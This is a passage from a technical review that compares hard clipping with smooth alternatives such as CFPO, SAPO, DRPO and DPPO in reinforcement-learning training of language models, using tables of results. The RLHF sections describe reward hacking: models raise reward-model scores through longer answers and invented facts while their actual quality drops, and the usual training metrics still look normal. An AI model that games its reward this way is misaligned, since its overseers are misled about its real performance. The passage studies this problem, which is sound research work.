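|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hard clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO, no lower bound | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DGPO, n = 1 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At a ratio r of 0.01, GPPO's gradient is 80 times as large as that of a method with no limit. But the criticism of CISPO applies only if CISPO has a lower bound such as 0.8. *MiniMax-M1* states that its experiments used no lower bound, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives a lower bound of zero. In both cases the capped ratio falls with r, so the gradient shrinks exactly as the ordinary gradient does. This form of CISPO has no special tendency to diverge near zero, though it also does nothing to stop a token's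 ratio from getting there.

### The methods side by side

The table gives the gradient weight for a token with an advantage of +1. The limits ε and δ and the share α are 0.2 in every rule that uses them. DRPO has two rows because its weight depends on the token's old probability. TROLL's weight depends on the whole distribution, so its row assumes two possible tokens, an old probability of 0.4 for the sampled token, and a KL limit of 0.013, which is reached when the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2.

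| Method | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.19 | r = 1.21 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3O, temperature 2, without its KL penalty | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| SAPO, temperature 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| SPO, CFPO | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −1.50 | −4.00 |
| DRPO, old probability 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
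| DRPO, old probability 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PSPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TROLL | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.59 |
| CISPO, GPPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Only PPO and TROLL show the jump, a large change between the 1.19 and 1.21 columns. The last two columns cover tokens well past the usual boundary, where the smooth methods differ even in the direction of the update. At a ratio of 2, SAPO still pushes the token outward at 79% of the ordinary strength, while SPO pushes it back at four times the ordinary strength.

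These differences determine which of clipping's three faults each method addresses.

| Method | Removes the jump | Keeps the reward signal past the limit | Adds a restoring gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Yes | Yes, fading | Only through its KL penalty |
| SAPO | Yes | Yes, fading | No |
| SPO, CFPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| DRPO | Yes | Past PPO's boundary, for rare tokens | Yes, after a shift of δ |
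| PSPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| TROLL | No | Partly, along the limit | Yes |
| CISPO, GPPO | Yes | Yes | No |

These methods are difficult to compare with hard clipping because each changes more than the jump in the gradient at the clipping boundary. If SAPO, CISPO or GPPO trains better than GRPO, the reason might be that it is smoother or only that it is looser. A GRPO run with much wider boundaries would help separate these two explanations. If SPO or CFPO is more stable, the reason might be its restoring gradient or the smaller steps it takes inside the boundary. A lower learning rate could partly imitate those smaller steps.

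A cleaner test would vary only how sharply the weight falls. SAPO's temperature can't do this, because raising it makes the limit tighter as well as steeper. A more suitable rule could keep the weight at 1 up to a ratio of 1.2 − w, lower it linearly to 0 at 1.2 + w, and keep it at 0 beyond that. The weight at 1.2 would be one half for any w, and the rule would approach hard clipping as w shrank. Because the rule would have no restoring gradient and no outward push on distant tokens, any difference in stability between small and moderate values of w would most likely come from the abruptness of the cutoff.

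## Do smooth limits train more stably than hard ones?

Developers of smooth limits usually report that their method trains for longer than hard clipping before it fails. Other groups have sometimes found that a smooth method collapsed on tasks where a hard limit remained stable. The comparisons are hard to interpret because they rarely change only the sharpness of the limit. A smooth method may last longer just because it takes smaller steps, or because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

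### Using each batch up to 16 times

Çağatan and colleagues ran the largest set of comparisons, training 80 models with either GRPO or CFPO, the quadratic penalty that pulls tokens back toward the boundary. They trained 48 of these models with TRL on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, taking between 2 and 16 gradient steps on each batch. Both methods used ε = 0.2 and no KL penalty. The table shows percent accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500. Unlike the base models, the Instruct models had already learned to follow instructions before this training.

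| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO, 4 uses | GRPO, 8 uses | GRPO, 16 uses | CFPO, 4 uses | CFPO, 8 uses | CFPO, 16 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 3B base | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B base | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 20.6 |
| 1.5B Instruct | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3B Instruct | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
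| 7B Instruct | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

At 16 uses, GRPO failed on every model. CFPO failed on the 7B base model and got much worse on the 1.5B base model, but mostly held up on the other four. Each entry comes from a single run, but CFPO beat GRPO on all six models at 16 uses, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the methods were equally good.

CFPO's extra stability did not make the models better at mathematics. Its best MATH500 score for each model was between 3.6 points below GRPO's best and 1.8 points above it, and a score on 500 problems has a sampling error of about 2 points. On the 3B base model and the two larger Instruct models, no run with either method improved on the untrained model by as much as 3 points, so for those models the experiment mainly measured how well each method avoids making the model worse.

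CFPO often scored lower than GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With four uses of each batch, the 7B base model scored 66.1% with CFPO and 76.2% with GRPO, and the 1.5B base model scored 57.0% with CFPO and 72.9% with GRPO. With eight uses, the 1.5B model's GSM8K score under CFPO fell to 28.0%, even though its MATH500 score was still 53.0%. Çağatan and colleagues found that these models more often left answers unfinished or wrote them in the wrong language, and attribute the gap to weaker instruction following. That explanation fits the base models better than the 7B Instruct model, which scored 83.9% with CFPO and 90.6% with GRPO.

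### Would smaller steps have done the same?

CFPO reduces a token's gradient well before the boundary, so it might be more stable because it learns more slowly. Its rewards did rise more gradually than GRPO's in these runs.

Differences in learning rate may explain why GRPO worked with eight uses of each batch on the 7B models but not on the smaller ones. Çağatan and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 1.5B and 3B models and 10⁻⁶ for the 7B models. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of uses gives a rough measure of how far training could push the policy on one batch. By this measure, GRPO worked at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and failed at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the smaller models, and it worked at 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ and failed at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the 7B models. A single threshold between 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ would fit all six models, much like the threshold that Song and colleagues found with stale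 data.

If that decided the outcome, GRPO with a lower learning rate might also have survived 16 uses, but the experiments didn't include such a run. CFPO's failures don't follow the pattern, since it failed on the 7B base model at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ but worked on the 3B base model at 4.8 × 10⁻⁵.

This explanation depends on the gradient reduction being uneven, because Adam would largely undo a uniform one. CFPO's reduction grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, so the first step on each batch is at full strength and later steps are weaker. Adam adapts too slowly to cancel a change that repeats with every batch.

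The other 32 models provide more direct evidence on abrupt updates. Çağatan and colleagues trained them in verl, all from the 3B base model, and measured the KL divergence between consecutive policies. The divergence was about the same for both methods throughout training, although it should have been larger with GRPO if hard clipping caused abrupt updates. The researchers conclude that large shifts between policies don't explain the difference in stability.

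An average over all tokens could hide sharp changes at a few positions, so the measurement doesn't completely rule out abrupt updates. It also counts against the smaller-steps explanation, because CFPO's policy moved about as far as GRPO's. Entropy fell considerably faster with GRPO. Perhaps CFPO's penalty changed the direction of the updates more than their size, by limiting probability increases for tokens that GRPO would have kept reinforcing.

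### SAPO on a mixture-of-experts model

CFPO is stricter than hard clipping, but SAPO, which fades gradients with a sigmoid, is much looser. Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on mathematics with a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They took four gradient steps on each batch and compared it with GSPO and with GRPO plus R2, a form of routing replay.

Both baselines collapsed early. SAPO kept improving without routing replay and reached higher accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Gao and colleagues claim only that SAPO stays stable for longer, and they write that all the methods "may ultimately exhibit signs of instability".

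The collapse of GRPO with R2 is unsurprising, because clipping with R2 also became unstable at four updates per batch in the routing replay experiments by Zheng and colleagues. R3, the other form of routing replay, did better in those experiments, so it would have been a stronger baseline for SAPO.

GSPO's collapse is harder to explain. The paper that introduced GSPO reported stable training on a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, and Gao and colleagues say they used that paper's settings. Several people, including GSPO's lead author, worked on both papers, so inexperience with the baseline probably wasn't the cause. Training with a hard limit on whole responses was stable in one of the team's experiments and collapsed in another, so each result is weaker evidence about hard limits in general.

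The test should also have included a run with no limit. At a temperature of 1, SAPO's limit is so loose that removing it would have made a difference only for a few extreme tokens. If the run without a limit had also outlasted GSPO and GRPO, SAPO's advantage would have come from dropping fewer tokens, and the shape of the sigmoid would hardly have mattered.

Gao and colleagues also used SAPO to train the Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text. They trained an early 30-billion-parameter version on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, with two gradient steps per batch. SAPO again outperformed both baselines with the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that a smooth limit works in a large production run, although the same control is missing here too.

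### A temperature of 0.95 or 1.05

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues raises doubts about how much a single run can show. They kept the temperature for tokens with positive advantages at 1 and tried three values for tokens with negative advantages. Training was most stable at 1.05, less stable at 1, and clearly unstable at 0.95. They conclude that gradients from bad responses contribute more to instability and that fading them faster helps.

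The trouble is that these temperatures give almost identical gradient weights.

| Ratio of a token in a bad response | Weight at 0.95 | Weight at 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The weights differ by about one percentage point when a token's probability has fallen by half, and by at most about four points for any token that has become less likely. The difference is largest, at about six points, when a token in a bad response has become roughly three times as likely. The gradient corrects this increase by lowering the token's probability, so weakening the gradient should make training less stable, if it has any effect.

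Yang and colleagues, by comparison, multiplied advantages by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 and saw little change. Random errors mostly cancel, whereas a bias of one point in the same direction can accumulate over thousands of updates and might then determine whether a run very close to collapse does collapse. The order of the three runs may also have been luck. Three runs would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeats.

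Both possibilities weaken the main comparison. If a difference this small can determine whether a run collapses, so could many incidental differences between SAPO and GSPO. If the temperature result was due to chance, the baselines' early collapse may have been partly due to chance too, because those runs weren't repeated either.

### Tests by other groups

Developers often choose the settings for both their own method and its rivals, a weakness that independent tests help address. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several algorithms that other groups had developed. They trained models to act as agents over many turns, on tasks such as household chores in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated website and box-pushing puzzles. Most runs used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

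To make the comparison fair, the team first trained the model on its own successful attempts, then added a penalty for badly formatted output and, where necessary, a KL penalty. It ran each algorithm with its default settings before searching for better ones, and continued until the success rate varied little over the last fifth of training.

Their result is the opposite of Gao and colleagues'. Training collapsed under what they call tolerant clipping, a group that includes SAPO and CISPO, but improved steadily under GSPO's hard limit on whole responses. They had no stake in hard limits at the start, but gained one when they went on to build their own method, SAMPO, around response-level clipping.

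The tuning results suggest that SAPO had problems besides a loose limit. Raising its temperature tightens the limit, which should have helped if looseness were the only problem. Instead, the success rate on ALFWorld fell by 9.9 percentage points when the temperature went from 1 to 2, and by another 9.2 from 2 to 3. This may be because a higher temperature also weakens corrections. If a token in a bad response has doubled in probability, the gradient pushing it back down has a weight of 0.79 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.18 at 3.

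GSPO was sensitive to its settings too. The first narrowing of its clipping range raised the success rate by 3.4 points, and the second lowered it by 9.9 points. Other parts of the setup had larger effects. Training first on successful attempts added 20.7 points to GRPO's success rate, and the KL penalty added 18.1.

The two teams' findings might both be right, since their experiments differed. SAPO beat GSPO on a large mixture-of-experts model that wrote long mathematical answers, but lost to it on a small dense model that acted over many turns. Comparing the two methods also can't isolate the effect of smoothness, because SAPO gradually reduces the weight of individual tokens, while GSPO drops whole responses.

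### PSPO and fresh data

Dwyer and colleagues tested several smooth methods, including SAPO, P3O and their own PSPO, on small models with three runs each. As explained earlier, PSPO in effect multiplies the unclipped gradient by a constant. They also trained GRPO without clipping by using each batch only once, so that every ratio was 1. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, with a dash where the paper gives no result.

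| Method | 0.5B, trained on GSM8K | 0.5B, trained on GSM8K and MATH | 1.5B, trained on both | Math-1.5B, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 54.1 | 49.4 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| GRPO on fresh data, no clipping | 56.0 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| P3O | 44.5 | 50.1 | – | 78.8 |
| SAPO | 31.8 | 50.3 | – | 79.2 |
| PSPO | 53.0 | 50.9 | 73.8 | 79.9 |

On Math-1.5B, a model that had already been through extra training on mathematical text, all the smooth methods beat GRPO with clipping by more than 8 points. PSPO also led on the harder MATH problems, with 59.6% compared with 52.3%. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that a smooth limit is most useful when a model has existing knowledge to protect.

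But GRPO on fresh data did almost as well as PSPO. On Math-1.5B it scored 78.4% on GSM8K and 58.3% on MATH, within 1.5 points of PSPO on both. It also beat GRPO with clipping on GSM8K in every column. A trainer that can generate new responses for every update can therefore get most of PSPO's lead over clipping on this model without a substitute for clipping.

The other models show no consistent advantage for smooth limits. On the smallest model, SAPO scored 22 points below clipped GRPO when trained on GSM8K alone, but slightly above it when MATH was added. TOPR, another alternative to clipping, treats good and bad responses differently. It ended at 2.8% on GSM8K, while the 0.5B model scored 16.9% before training. Dwyer and colleagues suspect that TOPR doesn't work well with GRPO's advantages.

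These scores are weak evidence about collapse, because the team evaluated the version of each model that did best on a validation set during training. A run that peaked and then collapsed would still get its peak score. The team also counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the response.

In a shorter exploratory test with a 7B model, GRPO on fresh data collapsed to 0% on MATH, while PSPO scored 55.8% and clipped GRPO scored 53.6%. The clipping boundary played no part in the collapse, because every ratio in that run was 1. Each method was run only once, so chance or a difference in settings could explain the result.

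### Hard or smooth, ratio or shift

The ideal experiment would separately vary how sharp the limit is and which quantity it limits. Yao and colleagues came closest to this by comparing two hard rules, GRPO and DPPO, with two smooth ones, SPO and their own DRPO. GRPO and SPO limit the probability ratio, while DPPO and DRPO limit the shift in probability. The comparison also included a fifth method with no limit.

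They ran all five on mathematics in six settings. One was the test with 1,460 solvable problems, another used a dense model with 4 billion parameters, and the other four used mixture-of-experts models with 30 or 35 billion parameters. In two of these, the team also worsened the mismatch between the generating and training software by switching to 8-bit numbers, either for generation alone or for both. The trainer took two, four or eight gradient steps per batch, depending on the model.

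| | Limit on the ratio | Limit on the probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | GRPO: generally unstable | DPPO: stable on the 30B model, but often slower and less accurate than DRPO |
| Smooth | SPO: generally unstable | DRPO: stable in all six settings |

GRPO and SPO did worst with 8-bit numbers, often collapsing before they reached a reasonable accuracy. DRPO matched or beat every other method in every setting. The method with no limit sometimes did very well, but its accuracy fell in three of the six settings. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy dropped from 25% to 17%.

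Taken at face value, these results mean that stability depended on which quantity was limited, while smoothness improved speed and accuracy. Training was unstable with a limit on the ratio and stable with a limit on the shift, whether the limit was smooth or hard. That would fit the earlier evidence that ratios are a poor guide for rare tokens.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) supports the part about the ratio. GRPO and GSPO without extra stabilizers both collapsed on very stale data, at steps 429 and 424. DPPO scored about 2.5 points higher than GRPO and 1.3 points higher than GSPO at the same staleness. All three have hard limits. A staleness-adaptive limit combined with GSPO and R3 scored about 2 points higher than DPPO.

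### The missing scale of the smooth limits

The table is less convincing because the hard and smooth versions had different limits. GRPO's boundaries were 0.8 and 1.28, and DPPO's threshold was 0.15. For SPO and DRPO, the paper gives only a threshold of 12.5, which is ambiguous.

Taken literally, a threshold of 12.5 would mean that SPO barely limits most tokens. In a good response, a token's weight would reach zero only at a ratio of 13.5, so a token that started at 5% could rise to 67.5% before SPO stopped increasing its probability. In a bad response, a token's weight would stay at or above 0.92 as its probability fell.

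If the number is instead the multiplier in front of the penalty, as one caption suggests, both limits were 0.04. SPO would then be five times as strict as CFPO, and a rare token in a good response would get a weight of −24 if rounding errors alone doubled its ratio.

On the first reading, SPO was too loose to be a fair test of a smooth ratio limit. On the second, it was so tight that its collapse with 8-bit numbers is unsurprising. Either way, the team didn't test a smooth limit near the usual boundary of 1.2, so SPO's failure doesn't conflict with CFPO's success. The paper reports tuning for DPPO, DRPO and a KL penalty, but not for SPO or GRPO.

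DRPO's results favor the second reading. Under the first reading, DRPO would be almost the same as having no limit, yet it stayed stable in the three settings where the method with no limit got worse. Yao and colleagues' other value, 2.5, would also correspond to a limit of exactly 0.2, which is a common choice. These are only clues, and Gao and colleagues' temperature experiment suggests that tiny differences in weight may sometimes matter, or appear to.

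Even on the second reading, switching from DPPO to DRPO changes three things at once. It removes the jump, adds a restoring gradient, and makes the limit nearly four times as strict, at 0.04.

### Which part of DRPO helps?

Yao and colleagues' hybrid applies DRPO's penalty only outside DPPO's limit, and it did about as well as DRPO. On the second reading, the hybrid has a larger jump than hard clipping, so the correction outside the limit appears to matter more than smoothness. Wang and colleagues' 2019 results for rollback on simulated robots are consistent with this.

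The type of correction also seems to matter. The hybrid did worse when the team replaced its penalty outside the limit with SPO's or with one based on the squared log-ratio, which the developers of the Kimi models use. Both alternatives measure proportional change, so they react strongly to rare tokens.

Other smooth penalties also failed. DRPO and SPO trained less stably when their penalties weren't scaled by the size of the advantage, both on the 1,460-problem test and with 8-bit numbers. An ordinary KL penalty for distance from the old policy also has no cutoff, and it did worse than DRPO in all six settings.

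Developers of smooth methods often blame one another's designs for instability. Yao and colleagues fault SPO's unbounded weights, Dwyer and colleagues fault sigmoids, and Fu and colleagues fault how CISPO and GPPO treat tokens with near-zero probability. If all of these criticisms are right, smoothness alone probably doesn't make training stable.

### When a hard limit catches up

Part of DRPO's lead over DPPO came from the choice of DPPO's threshold. The main comparison used 0.15 in every setting, but when Yao and colleagues tried several thresholds with 8-bit numbers for both generation and training, DPPO did best at 0.6, where it performed about as well as DRPO.

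A threshold of 0.6 is so loose that DPPO can drop a token from a good response only if its probability started below 40%, and one from a bad response only if it started above 60%. This probably helped because of the low precision. When rounding errors alone can shift a probability by a large amount, a threshold of 0.15 removes many tokens that training has barely affected. Similarly, Qi and colleagues had earlier stabilized a collapsing run by dropping a token only if it came from a bad response and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5.

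A well-placed hard cutoff was therefore enough in one of the settings where GRPO and SPO struggled most. But DPPO needed a different threshold for each precision, while DRPO worked with the same setting throughout. Penghui Qi, who led the work on DPPO, is also a lead author on the DRPO paper, so the DRPO team probably knew how to get good results from DPPO.

With 16-bit numbers on the same 30-billion-parameter model, DRPO learned faster and finished with higher accuracy than DPPO did at its best threshold, 0.15. DPPO also trained stably in that setting, so the smooth method's benefit there was better performance rather than protection from collapse.

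## Does the evidence hold when the reward comes from human preferences?

Most of the comparisons so far used rewards from a program that checks answers. Only a few experiments have used a learned reward model to compare ratio clipping with a replacement. The replacement also did better in most of these, but they mainly measure a different failure, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

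### Rising reward, worse answers

A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, so a policy can raise its score by exploiting the model's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward over-optimization (*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2025).

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a typical case in which the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with ordinary PPO. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers correspondingly better. The answers grew longer, the model assigned higher probability to its own wording, and it moved away from the reference model. The team called this "pattern collapse" because the model had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

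The reward model's mistakes help explain this. In the pairs where its scores conflicted most with human preferences, the team found that it had given higher scores to longer Chinese answers that invented facts and lower scores to English answers that admitted a lack of information. *AutoRule* (2025) cites a result in which PPO with answer length as its only reward performed about as well as PPO with a learned reward model.

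The usual monitoring can miss reward exploitation because the optimization succeeds, but at the wrong task, whereas the reward falls when optimization fails in a numerical collapse. For example, the PPO code for RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* records the policy loss, the value loss, the approximate KL divergence from the old policy, and the clip fraction, and all four can look normal while the policy is exploiting the reward model.

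The distinction doesn't exactly match the type of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that models can also focus too much on format when a rule-based program scores their mathematics. Still, a program that compares an answer with the known solution has fewer flaws to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences.

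Changing the shape of the clipping function doesn't correct a wrong reward. Suppose a model writes two equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores the longer one half a point higher. If the trainer measures each answer against the other, the longer one gets an advantage of +0.5 and the shorter one −0.5. Hard clipping and a smooth limit both use these advantages, so both start by pushing the model toward longer answers. They can differ in how far each batch moves the policy and which tokens move most.

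### What stabilized PPO in 2023

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested many possible remedies for pattern collapse. Changing the clipping range had little effect and didn't stabilize training the way a KL penalty did. Results were also hard to tell apart across different caps on the gradient norm.

The team limited the rewards by rescaling them to a standard range and clipping anything beyond 0.3 standard deviations from the average. Training then looked stable, but the reward, the answer length and the distance from the reference model all kept drifting upward, so the team expected a longer run to collapse as well.

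The only two constraints that gave lasting stability were a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, with a weight of 0.05, and a bonus for higher entropy. The entropy bonus was so sensitive that changing one threshold by 10% made training fail. The team recommended the KL penalty but noted that Anthropic had seen little effect from such a penalty, though with a weight of only 0.001.

The final recipe, PPO-max, combined the KL penalty with rescaled rewards, a value function trained in advance, and some continued training on ordinary text. Training was stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the trained model 62% of the time and the starting model 5% of the time, with the rest ties. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the trained model 44% of the time and the starting model 30% of the time.

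These findings are consistent with the 2024 RLHF experiments in which removing clipping made no meaningful difference. They also make sense because reward exploitation builds up over many batches, and only the KL penalty limits that gradual drift.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* argues that the KL penalty restricts what the policy can learn and can lower final performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports better results from penalizing large gradients, which steers training toward regions where the reward model is more accurate. In RLHF, a GPT judge preferred answers from this method more often than those from training with a KL penalty.

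### CFPO against clipped RLOO

Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 models to compare clipping with CFPO on mathematics, but only four using a learned reward model. Work on smooth limits typically includes few tests with learned reward models. Becker and colleagues tested TROLL on mathematics and code, and Dwyer and colleagues tested PSPO on mathematics.

The four RLHF runs started from a version of Llama-3-8B already trained to follow instructions. Two runs used the baseline, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), and two used CFPO, with and without a KL penalty in each case. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. These runs used two answers per prompt, so an answer's advantage was its reward minus the other's. The team kept the default settings of OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, and for CFPO changed only the objective, replacing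 the clipped one with a quadratic penalty.

AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judges the trained model's answers to be better than a reference model's. Its length-controlled version estimates what this win rate would be if both answers were equally long. IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to more difficult requests. The last column averages six tests of general ability, and all scores are percentages.

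| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval | Arena-Hard | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 5.2 | 3.5 | 59.6 | 6.5 | 60.3 |
| Clipped RLOO | 7.3 | 18.2 | 47.0 | 21.8 | 53.1 |
| Clipped RLOO, no KL penalty | 8.2 | 16.4 | 44.1 | 22.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 11.3 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 20.1 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 11.6 | 16.1 | 54.2 | 22.5 | 57.2 |

During training, RLOO's answers grew longer as its reward rose, while CFPO's stayed about the same length. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that wordiness inflated RLOO's win rate. The AlpacaEval scores support this: RLOO scored slightly higher than CFPO on the raw measure but 4 points lower after adjusting for length.

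CFPO probably didn't avoid the problem entirely. Controlling for length also cut its win rate by a third, from 17.1% to 11.3%, but raised the original model's score. This suggests CFPO's answers to these prompts were longer than the original model's too.

Both methods made the model worse at following precise instructions. Its IFEval score fell by 4 points with CFPO and by nearly 13 with RLOO.

General ability fell by 4% to 5% of its original level with CFPO and by 12% to 16% with RLOO. The losses were concentrated in three tests of science questions and common sense. On one of them, Winogrande, the model's score fell from 71.9% to 61.7% with CFPO and to 53.6% with RLOO. Each Winogrande question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. But scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed with either method, and RLOO with the KL penalty raised the model's score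 in grade-school mathematics from 76.2% to 81.3%.

Some of the apparent loss may be a change in style. Evaluation software often scores tests like Winogrande by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different wordings. RLHF changes those probabilities, so the score can fall even if the model can still answer correctly.

The KL penalty made little difference, but its weight was only 0.0001, one five-hundredth of the weight that stabilized PPO in 2023. The two projects scaled their rewards differently, so the weights aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the experiment mostly compares clipping and CFPO when there is almost no protection against drift from the reference model. Clipped RLOO with a stronger penalty might have retained more of the model's abilities.

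### Would slower learning do the same?

CFPO exploited the reward model less, but this may be only because its penalty slowed its learning. In the RLHF runs, RLOO's reward climbed quickly and then leveled off, while CFPO's rose gradually throughout. So at the same point in training, CFPO had probably moved less far from the original model.

A fair test would compare the two methods at the same reward or the same distance from the starting model. Çağatan and colleagues measured only the KL divergence between consecutive policies, which doesn't determine that distance, because small steps in one direction can take a model further than large steps back and forth. A smaller effective step could therefore explain the results.

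CFPO's final scores were about as good as RLOO's on Arena-Hard and raw AlpacaEval, with much smaller drops elsewhere, which is some evidence that CFPO didn't just learn less. But RLOO's reward leveled off early, so an earlier RLOO checkpoint might have had most of the improvement with smaller drops. Testing earlier checkpoints, or running RLOO with a lower learning rate, would help settle this.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studies a method that learns from a fixed set of human preferences without an explicit reward model. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the results with a separate reward model in place of human readers. A wider clipping range allowed larger changes to the model, and the method's penalty had an effect much like stopping training early. This is only an analogy because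 the algorithm differs from PPO, but it shows why experiments have to control for how far the model has moved from its starting point before crediting the shape of the limit.

### A hard cutoff can also beat clipping

Qi and colleagues compared GRPO with DPPO, their method that puts a hard cutoff on the probability shift, in two RLHF settings. They trained Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, and Qwen3-4B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. An 8-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards. In both settings, DPPO's reward rose faster than GRPO's and finished higher.

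This shows that DPPO was better at raising the reward model's score, but people don't necessarily prefer answers that score higher. To check the answers separately, the team ran AlpacaEval on Qwen3-4B models. The appendix says these models were trained on UltraFeedback, whereas the main text pairs Qwen3-4B with the Anthropic dialogues. The win rates and lengths below are from step 150.

| Model | Reward, step 150 | Reward, step 450 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Average length |
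|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | – | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

At step 150, DPPO's higher reward came with better AlpacaEval scores. After that, its reward kept rising, gaining another 19 points by step 450, but AlpacaEval scores fell, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A chart of the reward alone would have made the later model look much better.

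The choice of step 150 may also favor DPPO. The paper doesn't specify whether GRPO's later versions declined too. GRPO's reward at step 450 was still below DPPO's at step 150, so GRPO may have been able to train longer before exploitation outweighed its improvement. Comparing the best version from each run would be fairer.

Even with that uncertainty, these results weaken the case that smoothness explains CFPO's success. DPPO kept a hard cutoff and still beat ratio clipping by 3.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, about the same as CFPO's 4-point lead. The models and baselines differ, so the similar margins are partly a coincidence, but a method can evidently improve on ratio clipping in RLHF without removing the hard cutoff.

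The answer lengths are also evidence against clipping as the cause of wordiness. Both methods shortened Qwen3-4B's answers, and GRPO, which clips the ratio, shortened them more. Whether answers grow longer probably depends more on the starting model and on which answers the reward model scores highly than on the clipping rule.

AlpacaEval is an imperfect check because its judge is a language model, which may share some of the reward model's preferences. The team reports that its 4-billion-parameter DPPO model set a new record on the AlpacaEval community leaderboard, but one test with an automated judge is limited evidence of what people would prefer.

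### A limit that fades to zero

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, tested a smooth limit that doesn't pull tokens back. They replaced the clipped objective with the loss

( max( 0, 0.2 − sign(A) · log r ) )²

For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient on its log-probability is proportional to 0.2 − log r. It falls by about half when r reaches 1.1 and reaches zero at about 1.22. Beyond that point, the token gets no gradient, as under PPO, but the gradient shrinks to zero gradually instead of jumping there.

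The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and the same reward model in every run. The trainer made four passes over each batch. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the final reward over three runs.

| Source of advantages | Hard clipping | Smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's value function | 0.195 ± 0.110 | 0.500 ± 0.158 |
| GRPO, two answers per prompt | 0.488 ± 0.080 | 0.457 ± 0.027 |

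The smooth loss raised the reward under PPO but not under GRPO. The PPO difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs per method. Under GRPO, the final rewards varied less with the smooth loss, but three runs are too few to show that it makes training more consistent.

The GRPO comparison is a cleaner test of the limit's shape than the PPO comparison. The new loss uses only the sign of the advantage, so under PPO it also discards how much better or worse than expected a token was. Discarding this could have helped if the value function's estimates were noisy. Under GRPO with two answers per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation already makes almost all advantages the same size, so ignoring their size changes little. The GRPO comparison showed no gain in reward.

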